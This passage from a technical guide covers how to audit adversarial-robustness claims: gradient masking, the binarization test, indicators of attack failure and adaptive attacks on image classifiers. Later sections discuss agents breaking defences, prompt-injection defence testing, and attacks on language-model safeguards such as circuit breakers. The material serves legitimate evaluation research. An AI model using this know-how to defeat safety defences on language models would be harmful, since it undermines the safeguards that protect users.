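| Ensemble diversity (Pang) | two almost identical attacks gave noticeably different results, and each used only 10 steps | 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01 | 0% |
| Mixup inference (Pang) | an attack designed for the defence did little better than one that ignored it | about 57% accuracy at ε = 8/255 | 43.9%, against 42.5% without the defence |
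| Sparse Fourier transform (Bafna) | the claim allowed changes to 55 pixels of a digit, but 25 are enough to change a person's answer | over 75% accuracy | half the digits fooled by changing about 15 pixels or fewer, as without the defence |

The ensemble diversity defence, which trains several networks to make different mistakes, seemed robust mainly because the original attack stopped too early. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Three repetitions from different starting points reduced it to 7%, and another kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and works back towards the original, lowered it to zero. A reviewer who finds an inconsistency in the reported results can therefore tell that the attack was weak, but not whether the model masks its gradients.

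A short table of results may contain no inconsistencies because it contains so few figures. Roth and colleagues reported that their method detected 71.4% of adversarial examples, and gave few other figures. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in the paper but suggested that the lack of detail might itself be one. Their attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

### Passing the checklist while masking

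Developers soon began using the five signs to test their own defences. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) goes through them as "sanity checks" to rule out masking. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) does much the same, and treats high accuracy under transfer attacks as evidence that its model does not mask gradients. The model kept 83.5% to 91.5% accuracy on PGD examples computed on other networks. But transfer attacks are often weak, and a model that masks its gradients can also resist them.

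Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case. Any one of them is strong evidence that an attack missed adversarial examples, but results that show none of them may only mean that every attack missed the same examples. Gomes adds that such checklists mostly give a yes-or-no answer and don't show how misleading the gradients are or what the loss looks like around an image.

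Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, looked for a defence that passes the checklist and still masks. They chose Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network whenever it classifies a picture. For a weight or an internal value v, the network uses

ṽ = v + α · η

where η is random noise whose size matches the spread of the values in that layer, and training chooses the multiplier α. The network also receives adversarial training.

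Popovic and colleagues trained a noisy ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories and fine-tuned a noisy DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000. They also trained a matching network without noise for each. They attacked all the networks with ten steps of PGD from five random starts, then attacked the noisy ones again with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step for the ResNet and 5 for the DeiT. The table gives accuracy when the noise is in the weights and each layer has a single multiplier.

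| Network and budget | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The noise appears to help under ordinary PGD, but the noisy networks do worse under EOT than those without noise. All 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise follow this pattern. The networks still have considerable measured robustness, presumably from their adversarial training.

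The checklist probably misses this because a noisy gradient still points partly in the right direction. PGD still makes progress, though less than it should, so the attacks keep their usual order of strength. For instance, the noisy ResNet at 4/255 kept 71.24% accuracy under FGSM and 60.60% under PGD, as one would expect of a model with good gradients.

The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues did not run the five checks on their own networks. They relied on a report by the developers of Parametric Noise Injection that it passed, so the pass and the failure under EOT come from different trained models. The comparison with and without EOT does not depend on those checks, and it supports their recommendation that anyone testing a randomised defence should include EOT. They add that even EOT will not catch every case.

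### From claim to correction: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed this defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It copies each picture at several resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds all the copies into one network. Small classifiers then read an answer from several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines them:

1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all the scores in that layer.
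2. It subtracts each category's highest remaining score across the layers from all the scores for that category.
3. It returns the third-highest result for each category.

CrossMax makes it harder for one badly fooled layer to determine the answer. But each final score depends directly on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the image can change which ones. The gradient at the original image may therefore be a poor predictor of the final scores after pixel values change by a few levels.

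The developers claimed about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and more with it. The largest models were not public, so Zhang and colleagues used the released code to train their own versions without adversarial training. They attacked 100 test images at ε = 8/255 and repeated every test ten times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
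|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 ± 2.8% | 64.1 ± 2.4% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 ± 2.3% | 47.9 ± 2.7% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 ± 2.0% | 34.6 ± 4.0% |
| The same, computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6 ± 1.9% | 22.2 ± 2.1% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5 ± 2.3% | 19.5 ± 1.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and another loss | 11.3 ± 2.5% | 13.8 ± 2.1% |
| APGD, adapted in similar ways | 13.8 ± 2.5% | 15.9 ± 1.7% |
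| Best result from either attack | 10.9 ± 2.4% | 13.6 ± 1.4% |

The first warning sign is in the second and third rows, where ordinary PGD beats AutoAttack by almost 8 points. AutoAttack already includes improved versions of PGD, so it should not lose by that much. The gap shows that AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples that a gradient attack could find. Zhang and colleagues think the 500 steps helped PGD cope with the defence's randomness.

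The drop to 32.6% is even stronger evidence of gradient masking. For this test they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed adversarial examples on the simplified model, and tried them on the real defence. They needed the model's weights to build the simplified version, so this was not a black-box attack, but the reasoning behind comparing black-box and white-box attacks still applies. The simplified model's gradients led to many more adversarial examples than the defence's own gradients, so CrossMax was masking the defence's gradients.

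When an attack on this defence starts from a blank image, recognisable objects appear. This result did not reveal the problem, because the test allows changes far larger than 8 levels.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss on a flat slice through the space of images, with one direction leading towards an adversarial example and the other chosen at random. With the full defence, the surface was covered in sharp spikes. When they fixed the random choices, it became much smoother, although one significant dip remained. Averaging over many random choices also smoothed the overall shape but left small spikes. Randomness therefore caused much of the difficulty, and EOT was a sensible remedy. A unit test, explained in the next section, also showed that the original attack was too weak, with a pass rate of only 60%.

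Such a plot shows two of 3,072 directions, and the tester must already have found an adversarial example to define one of them. It is more useful for explaining why an attack performs poorly than for showing that a model is robust.

The standard deviations in the table describe how much the result varied between runs on the same 100 pictures, and do not include the uncertainty from testing so few. If the pictures are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for all such pictures is about 6% to 19% for a result of 11%, and about 52% to 71% for a result of 62%. These ranges are far apart, so 100 pictures are enough to show that the fall from 62% to 11% was not due to chance.

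A sample of 100 pictures is too small to establish a precise figure, or to show that adapted PGD is better than adapted APGD on this defence. With 1,000 pictures, the range around 11% would narrow to about 9% to 13%. The 11% is also only an upper bound, and it applies to models that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves. They did not test the larger, adversarially trained models behind the developers' best claims.

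### Errors in the critics' own attack

Fort discovered a serious error in the first version of that evaluation. The attack ran in several stages, each starting from the picture the previous one had produced. The code measured the limit of 8 levels from each stage's starting picture instead of from the original, so a red value of 100 could rise to 108 in the first stage, 116 in the second and 180 by the tenth.

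Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the limit, and shows an example that reached 83/255. Zhang and colleagues give a factor of ten in their correction. Fort also argues that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when the attack respects the limit. The corrected results, about 11% and 14%, are above zero but far below the defence's accuracy under AutoAttack.

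An attack outside the threat model cannot refute a claim made within it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to changes with a Euclidean size of up to 1.5. Breaking it with a different kind of change reveals something useful about the defence, but does not show that the claim was false.

An attack may exceed the perturbation limit while it searches, provided the final image is within it. The adapted APGD attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere allowed three times the limit for the first 30% of its steps, twice the limit for the next 30%, and the true limit for the rest. The larger early limits gave it more room to find a promising direction.

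To avoid repeating the error, Zhang and colleagues put the attack and the check in separate scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the final pictures. The second loads them and tests them against the original defence and data. For each picture, it can confirm that no value is more than 8 levels from the original and that the model gets it wrong. An error in the attack's stages would show up immediately, because the second script doesn't depend on how the attack reached its result.

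An auditor can save the adversarial images an attack finds and give them to the developer. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defences before publishing and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. All but one group replied, and those that did acknowledged that the attacks worked. Saved images can settle whether a successful attack was valid, but they can't show that an attack was too weak, because an attack that finds no adversarial example leaves nothing to save.

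### Reading a 2026 defence paper

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called oscillatory predictive learning. Its network represents features as groups of connected oscillators, which start from random positions and pull one another towards agreement. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. It never trains on adversarial examples.

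These are the main results on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Gradients averaged per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | – | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 5 | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomised defences | 20 | 76.63% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | – | 70.59% |

Some of these results are reassuring. PGD gets stronger with more steps, and Square Attack is weaker than the attacks that use gradients. Habibi and colleagues note that the opposite order would be a classic sign of masking. The same AutoAttack test reduced the accuracy of a closely related network, with four-dimensional instead of two-dimensional oscillators, to 0.03%, so the attack can work on this kind of model.

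Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network of a different design, however, lowered accuracy to 70.59%, compared with the headline figure of 76.63% under AutoAttack. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack, so the gradient attacks must have missed some adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that stronger attacks may lower accuracy further. A reviewer should therefore treat 70.59%, not 76.63%, as the upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound might be lower still if the reviewer counted a picture as robust only when it survived every attack in the table.

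This does not establish how much the model masks, or whether a better attack would lower its accuracy by one more point or by fifty. A reviewer could ask for several further results:

- Accuracy at larger budgets, up to at least 0.5. The published sweep varies the number of steps, which does not show whether a larger budget raises the attack's success.
- PGD with more averaging. Five gradients per step may be enough here, but on Ensemble Everything Everywhere more averaging kept improving the attack up to about 100.
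- The full AutoAttack on a version without randomness. One such version scored 76.81% in the AutoAttack test for randomised defences, so random starting positions probably do not explain the high accuracy. Without randomness, the standard version, which includes Square Attack, would be the natural test.
- An explanation for two training runs with identical listed settings, one of which reached 75.85% robust accuracy and the other 30.13%.

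Comparing the defence with its own baseline under each attack also helps. Without the predictive training, the oscillator network kept 64.98% accuracy under AutoAttack and 67.05% under the transfer attack. The training therefore seems to add 11.65 points under AutoAttack but only 3.54 under the transfer attack.

The same comparison is useful even when stronger attacks lower accuracy more, as expected. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a small module that rescales a network's internal signals and combine it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their model's accuracy falls from 62.43% under FGSM to 57.01% under 100-step PGD and 47.28% under AutoAttack. The same network without the module scores 47.51% under PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. An auditor who saw only the PGD results would credit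 the module with a 9.5-point improvement, but the improvement under AutoAttack is only 3 points.

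## Testing the attack before trusting its failure

A weak attack can fail without any warning sign in the developer's results. A more direct check is to run the attack on a model known to have adversarial examples. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure on the model being audited is no evidence of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences others have already broken, and on models the tester has deliberately broken. But success on another model is only weak reassurance, because each defence interferes with attacks in its own way. The test model should therefore resemble the defence being audited as closely as possible.

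### The binarization test

The binarization test comes from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). It keeps the whole defended network except for the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores. For each test picture, the tester does the following:

1. Make two sets of randomly altered copies. The inner copies stay well within the perturbation budget, and the outer copies use all of it. For the upload filter, the inner copies might change no value by more than 4 levels, while the largest change in every outer copy is exactly 8.
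2. Run all the copies through the network and record the features that reach the final layer.
3. Train a new final layer with only two answers: 0 for the original picture and the inner copies, and 1 for the outer copies.
4. Check that the new layer gets every copy right, and skip the picture if it doesn't. Each outer copy is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different answer from the original.
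5. Run the developer's attack on the new classifier, starting from the original picture, and record whether it finds any permitted picture that gets the answer 1.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The tester also has to give the new layer's scores the same range as the original layer's. In defensive distillation, for example, huge scores cause the masking. A new layer with smaller scores would remove that cause, so an attack that fails on the real model could pass the test.

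The planted examples may be so easy to find that any attack would pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a control that guesses at random within the perturbation budget, about as many times as the attack queries the model. If the control does almost as well as the attack, the attack's score is little evidence that the attack works.

The tester can make the test harder by using more inner copies or fewer outer ones, or by moving the new layer's dividing line closer to the outer copies, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach a near-perfect score on any version, it has failed the test. If it does, the tester compares that score with the control's.

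The test was run at several levels of difficulty on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. As the dividing line moved closer to the outer copies, the scores of PGD and APGD fell, but FAB's stayed at 1.0. FAB was also the strongest attack against the real defence, leaving 0.71% accuracy, compared with 8.16% for APGD and 32.32% for PGD.

Some defences also contain a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. For these defences, the tester keeps only outer copies that the detector accepts, so that an undetected adversarial example is sure to exist. But a detector built for the original task may accept almost everything in the new one, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore require the attack to pass a second, inverted test as well, in which it has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects.

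### Results on published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The remaining two were untested, so they are the best evidence that the test can find new problems.

One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, who had reported 60.15% robust accuracy. Their attack scored 0.04, meaning it found a planted example for only 4% of pictures. The low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to an error in the code. Some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the evaluation, so the model behaved differently while the attack was running. They froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the model's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

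The other was a detector of altered pictures by Yang and colleagues, separate from the speech recognition defence. The original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also made the altered picture's features resemble those of a normal picture. It scored 0.99 and lowered the reported accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

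Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack moved the model away from its own prediction instead of from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model when the model was already wrong. The test cannot reveal this error, because its new classifier labels every original picture correctly. In the other, for a defence by Zhang and Wang, the control succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

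A low score shows a flaw in the evaluation, but the defence may still be robust. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding a mistake in a proof, where the theorem may be true but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it. A low score also doesn't invalidate an attack's successes, because anyone can check the adversarial examples it found. For four of the 13 defences, even the later attacks that broke them scored below 0.95. Those scores only suggest that a still stronger attack exists.

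Zhang and colleagues applied the test to Ensemble Everything Everywhere and adjusted the new layer so that random guesses would not easily succeed. The developers' original attack found the planted examples only 60% of the time, which showed that it needed improvement. The score does not mean that the attack had missed adversarial examples for 40% of the real pictures, because the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than the real ones. The stronger attacks then established how far the accuracy fell.

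The standard version of the test is for networks whose final layer computes weighted sums of the features. Other designs need their own version. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to Verma and Swami's defence, which combines many small networks, by training a matching group of new final layers. They expect the test to be harder or impossible to adapt to some designs, such as classifiers based on generative models. If the masking happens in the part that the tester replaces, the new part has to reproduce it.

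### Six indicators of attack failure

A tester can also watch the attack while it runs on the real model. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) defines six measurements, each for a particular way a gradient-based attack can go wrong. It treats an attack as lowering a loss, so a lower loss is better for the attacker.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it triggers | Remedy |
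|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | the gradient at the original picture | the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| 2. Unstable predictions | the average relative change in the loss at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 | 10% or more | EOT |
| 3. Silent success | whether the attack found an adversarial example and then moved away from it | the final picture is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | return the best picture found |
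| 4. Incomplete optimisation | the share of the attack's total progress that came in the last 10 steps | 1% or more | more steps or larger ones |
| 5. Transfer failure | whether the result fools the real defence as well as the substitute model that the attack used | it fools only the substitute | a better substitute, or a loss that covers the whole defence |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | whether the attack succeeds with no limit on the change | it fails | a different loss |

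For the second indicator, L₀ is the loss at the original picture and Lᵢ is the loss at the i-th random point:

V = (1/100) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|

The indicator caps V at 1. If the loss is 2.0 at the picture and differs by 0.3 on average at the nearby points, V is 15% and the indicator triggers.

The fourth indicator uses the lowest loss that the attack has found so far, written L̂ₜ after t steps. For an attack with n steps,

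D = |L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋₁₀| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

Suppose an attack lowers the loss from 5.0 to 1.0 in total, and from 1.2 to 1.0 in its last ten steps. D is then 0.2 / 4.0, or 5%. The attack was still making progress when it stopped, and the indicator triggers.

The third indicator exposes a simple but widespread programming error. PGD can pass through a region of adversarial examples and out the other side. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last picture, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. AutoAttack has a related problem. If it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original picture, which is useless to a tester who wants to try the result on another model.

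The order of the checks saves computing time. The tester first measures indicators 1 and 2 on a small random sample (Pintor and colleagues used ten pictures). If even one picture is affected, the tester repairs the problem before running the full attack. After the attack, the tester checks indicators 3, 4 and 5 and repeats the attack on the affected pictures. If none of those three shows a problem and the attack still fails, the tester checks indicator 6 on another small sample.

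### Seven repaired evaluations

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defences, most of which others had already shown to be weak. They attacked 100 images per defence, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the original attack, under APGD with each of its two losses, and under the repaired attack.

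| Defence | Main indicators triggered | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (Papernot) | 1, 6 | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (Xiao) | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Image transformations (Guo) | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity (Pang) | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial example detector (Yu) | 4, 6 | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
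| JPEG compression (Das) | 1, 5 | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (Sotgiu) | 4, 6 | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every original attack had triggered at least two indicators. As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one. Accuracy fell to 0% and 48%, respectively, and neither run triggered any indicators.

The two APGD columns show that neither loss is always better. DLR breaks defensive distillation, where cross-entropy fails completely, but cross-entropy does far better against the detector by Yu and colleagues. DLR is also unreliable against deep neural rejection, which gives the classes almost equal scores on pictures unlike its training data and so makes the denominator of the DLR fraction extremely small.

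The indicators can also show that a repaired attack needs more work. For k-Winners-Take-All, the repaired attack averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points, a tenth as many as Tramèr and colleagues had used. It reduced accuracy to 9%, but indicators 4 and 6 still triggered on some pictures.

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six further models, five of them from RobustBench, at a budget of 8/255. All six triggered indicator 6. The unlimited attack failed on all ten sampled pictures for the model by Stutz and colleagues, and on two to five for each of the others. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable.

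That verdict is stronger than the evidence. They did not repair these attacks or find lower accuracies, and an attack that gets stuck far from the original picture may still work well within 8 levels of it. The full AutoAttack also includes two other attacks. The model by Carmon and colleagues, for example, kept 59% and 55% accuracy under the two versions of APGD, close to the 59.53% that Croce and Hein measured with the full AutoAttack. But an unlimited attack should never fail, so the result is a good reason to test these models further.

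A failed attack that triggers none of the indicators does not establish robustness either. The indicators detect only failures that someone has already described. Pintor and colleagues warn that a more powerful attack might still lower the model's accuracy, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

### Running an adaptive attack

The remedies for indicators 5 and 6 involve changing the attack's loss, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate. The tester has to understand why the defence might stop an existing attack and design a new one accordingly. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of any evaluation, because existing attacks and their default settings come from work on earlier defences.

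A tester can find which component of a defence makes an attack fail by removing the components and adding them back one at a time. Suppose the upload filter compresses each picture, resizes it at random and then classifies it with an ordinary network. The tester first attacks the network alone, which should succeed on nearly every picture. If it doesn't, the attack contains an error. The tester then adds the compression, using BPDA, and attacks again. Next comes the resizing with its random choices fixed, and finally the full defence with EOT. If the attack becomes much less successful after one of these additions, that component is either making the filter more robust or misleading the attack, and the tester can concentrate on it. The same method exposed CrossMax in Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

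**Choose a loss that matches the defence.** The loss should improve only when the attack gets closer to its goal. The developer's claim of 62% is about any misclassification, so the usual losses are suitable for testing it. But a user who uploads a prohibited picture needs the filter to choose a permitted category, and an attack that moves the picture from one prohibited category to another has achieved nothing. A better loss for that threat is

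(highest score of a permitted category) − (highest score of a prohibited category)

The attacker tries to increase the difference between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score, and succeeds once the wrong class scores higher. If the model has a detector, the loss must also account for keeping the image undetected. Deep neural rejection, for example, has an extra category for suspicious inputs. The original attack sometimes got stuck in that category, and the repaired attack avoided it.

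**The tester raises steps and restarts until the results stop changing.** The tester plots accuracy against the number of steps. If the filter keeps 62% accuracy after 100 steps, 55% after 200, 52% after 400 and 52% after 800, adding steps no longer strengthens the attack. The tester then does the same with random restarts and different step sizes. A flat curve does not rule out masking, as the scaled-weights example showed.

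**The attacks should differ from one another.** Running PGD alongside an older attack that differs from it only in starting point adds little. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack that needs no gradients and one that needs only the predicted label, because a defence that rounds its scores can stop the first but not the second. For a transfer attack, they advise making the substitute as similar to the defended model as possible and using adversarial examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since the model may have adapted to it.

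**Count an input as broken if any attack breaks it.** Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly, and each of two attacks breaks 30 of them. A developer who reports the result of the best attack will claim 70% robust accuracy. But if only five pictures are on both lists, the attacks have broken 55 different pictures, and robust accuracy is at most 45%. With c(a, x) equal to 1 if the model is still right on picture x after attack a, and 0 otherwise, the correct bound is

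mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ]

Accuracy that counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack can never be higher than the lowest accuracy under any single attack. The unaltered picture should count as one of the attempts, so that an attack like the one used by Sen and colleagues cannot raise the reported accuracy by correcting the model's mistakes.

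Carlini and colleagues published these recommendations in a longer checklist, which they call "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could meet every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not meet them all.

### Who can do this, and at what cost

Developers can run these tests most easily because they already have the model, code and training data. But Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily believe that it works. They advise developers to change their attitude completely at this point and try as hard as they can to break their own defence.

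Outsiders spend much of their time getting the defence to run. When Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. The attacks now require less originality. Zhang and colleagues partly broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere with existing techniques, and say this kind of work mainly involves applying known methods rigorously.

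The binarization test trains only one small layer per picture, and three of the six indicators need only a sample of pictures. Attacks on randomised or very uneven models can need far more computation. Averaging gradients over 2,000 points at each of 100 steps takes 200,000 gradient computations per picture.

AI agents could lower the cost of skilled labour. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents based on language models can break defences for image classifiers without human help. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences from a set of teaching exercises but 37% of those in real research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the defences in research code and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two did about equally well on the exercises.

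To build the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of research papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, according to the first version of their paper. Most of that code did not run even after a few hours of work, and they ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises, which they made by rewriting defences from the literature to be easy to analyse. An agent received the code, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and had to return altered pictures. It succeeded if the model's accuracy on these fell below half its accuracy on unaltered pictures. By that standard, an agent would have to lower the upload filter's accuracy from 62% to below 45%, so finding a smaller exaggeration of its robustness would not count as a success.

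The agents had to complete four stages, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it got stuck on the 51 real implementations:

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out PGD | 11 |

More than half of the failures came from trouble running the code or computing a gradient. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet obtained a gradient that pointed the wrong way, it never found the right fix. An auditor using this agent to look for gradient masking would therefore have missed the most important cases. The language model fees were only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so cost was not the obstacle.

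These figures date from 2025, and newer agents can probably do more, though *AutoAdvExBench* has not measured them. In a neighbouring field, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It treats this result as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

Automated testing has also exposed exaggerated claims about defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten such defences on five models with attacks that adapted to each defence, and found that fixed sets of attacks often make defences look better than they are. But published code for attacking and defending language models often contains bugs and inconsistent threat models, according to *AdversariaLLM* (2025).

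As with PGD, an automated attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the defence is robust. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, tried the method from *AutoDojo* with one model and found it hardly more successful than the original attacks. The paper therefore leaves the result out of its robustness tests, which is more careful than presenting the failure as a success for the defence.

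Some tools try to detect masking automatically before a full evaluation. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that such a screen was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. This figure comes from a single researcher's test of his own tool, and it doesn't show how many masked models the screen missed, which matters more for a safety decision.

### A test sequence before deployment

The tester should start with the quickest checks, since repairing the attack changes all the later results. The sequence below combines the binarization test and the six indicators with the steps of an adaptive attack. If the tester finds a problem at any step, they repair the attack and repeat the steps that the repair affects.

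| Step | What a pass rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the same picture several times, and check indicators 1 and 2 on a small sample | unnoticed randomness, missing gradients and a very unstable loss, at least on those pictures | the gradients may be smooth but point the wrong way |
| 2. Attack an undefended version, then add the components one at a time | an attack that fails even on an ordinary network | the full defence may mislead the attack |
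| 3. Attack the full defence with a matching loss, and check indicators 3 to 5 | lost successes, an attack that was still improving when it stopped, and a poor substitute model | the attack may be stuck where the model is still right |
| 4. Raise the steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, then raise the budget until the attack has no limit (indicator 6) | too few steps or restarts for this attack, and a search that fails even without a limit | the attack may work at large budgets and fail at the real one |
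| 5. Run the binarization test with the same attack and settings | an attack too weak to find the planted examples | the real adversarial examples may be harder to find, or the evaluation may use the attack wrongly |
| 6. Run AutoAttack, a label-only attack and a transfer attack | weaknesses that these attacks can find and the main attack missed | all the attacks may miss the same examples |
| 7. Save the altered pictures, check them with a separate script, and count each picture as broken if any attempt fooled the model | changes that exceed the budget, and averages that hide differences between attacks | an attack that nobody tried may succeed |

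A tester who only needs to know whether the filter is good enough can sometimes stop early. If the website requires 50% robust accuracy and the attack in step 3 lowers it to 40%, the filter has failed, as long as the altered pictures pass the check in step 7. Steps 4 to 6 are necessary when the attack fails and the developer wants to use that failure as evidence of robustness.

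## Whether the concept applies to language models, fine-tuning resistance and privacy

The test sequence for the upload filter relies on an attacker being able to change pixel values by tiny amounts. Language models take text, and words can't be changed this way, so a gradient attack on a language model can fail even when nothing masks the gradients. Developers also claim that models resist attempts to retrain away their safeguards or to reconstruct their private training data. Tests of those claims can fail in ways that resemble gradient masking.

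### Gradients in discrete text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The rest of the computation is smooth, so a tester can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the embeddings. But only some embeddings correspond to real tokens. An attack that follows the gradient has to end at one of these, and the nearest may be far from the point the gradient leads to.

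Suppose each embedding is a single number v, and the loss is

L(v) = 2v − 3v² − v³

The current token has the embedding v = 0, and the attacker can replace it with token A or token B. The gradient of the loss at 0 is 2, so the loss should rise as v rises.

| Replacement | Embedding | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | +2 | −2 |
| Token B | −4 | −8 | +8 |

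The model has no defence and the gradient at 0 is exact, but it points to the wrong token. An attacker who could enter any number would at least raise the loss to 0.3 by entering v = 0.29, although no token has that embedding.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in real models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. There are enormously many possible texts, and a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. One well-known gradient attack queries the target model 256,000 times to optimise a single short string.

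Zhang and colleagues' definition of masking is hard to apply to language models, because gradients are often a poor guide to adversarial examples even in language models that have no defence. The concept is more useful for comparing a defended language model with the same model without the defence, to see whether the defence makes the gradients a worse guide. A failed gradient attack does not show whether this has happened, and it is equally weak evidence of robustness and of masking.

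### Three reasons an attack can miss a weakness

If an attack missed a weakness in a language model, the defence may have masked the gradients, the search may have been hard even without the defence, or the test may have been too weak. These causes can occur together, but they produce different evidence.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | the defence makes the gradients misleading | the gradient attack works on the undefended model, and inputs computed on an undefended or simplified version also fool the defended one |
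| Hard search space | correct gradients do not lead to a useful change of wording | the gradient attack does poorly on the undefended model too, while attacks that work on the text succeed |
| Fixed or underpowered test | the tester reuses old prompts, or the attack stops too early | the same kind of attack succeeds once the tester adapts it or gives it more computing |

To show masking, the tester also has to find inputs that the gradient attack missed, because a working defence would also make the attack fail.

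### The re-evaluation of circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a training method by Zou and colleagues that disrupts a language model's internal representations of harmful material. They tested it against several attacks, including one that changes the embeddings directly, so the result need not correspond to real tokens. Although the size of the change was unlimited, this attack succeeded on only 15.7% of harmful requests for a model based on Mistral and 9.6% for one based on Llama 3.

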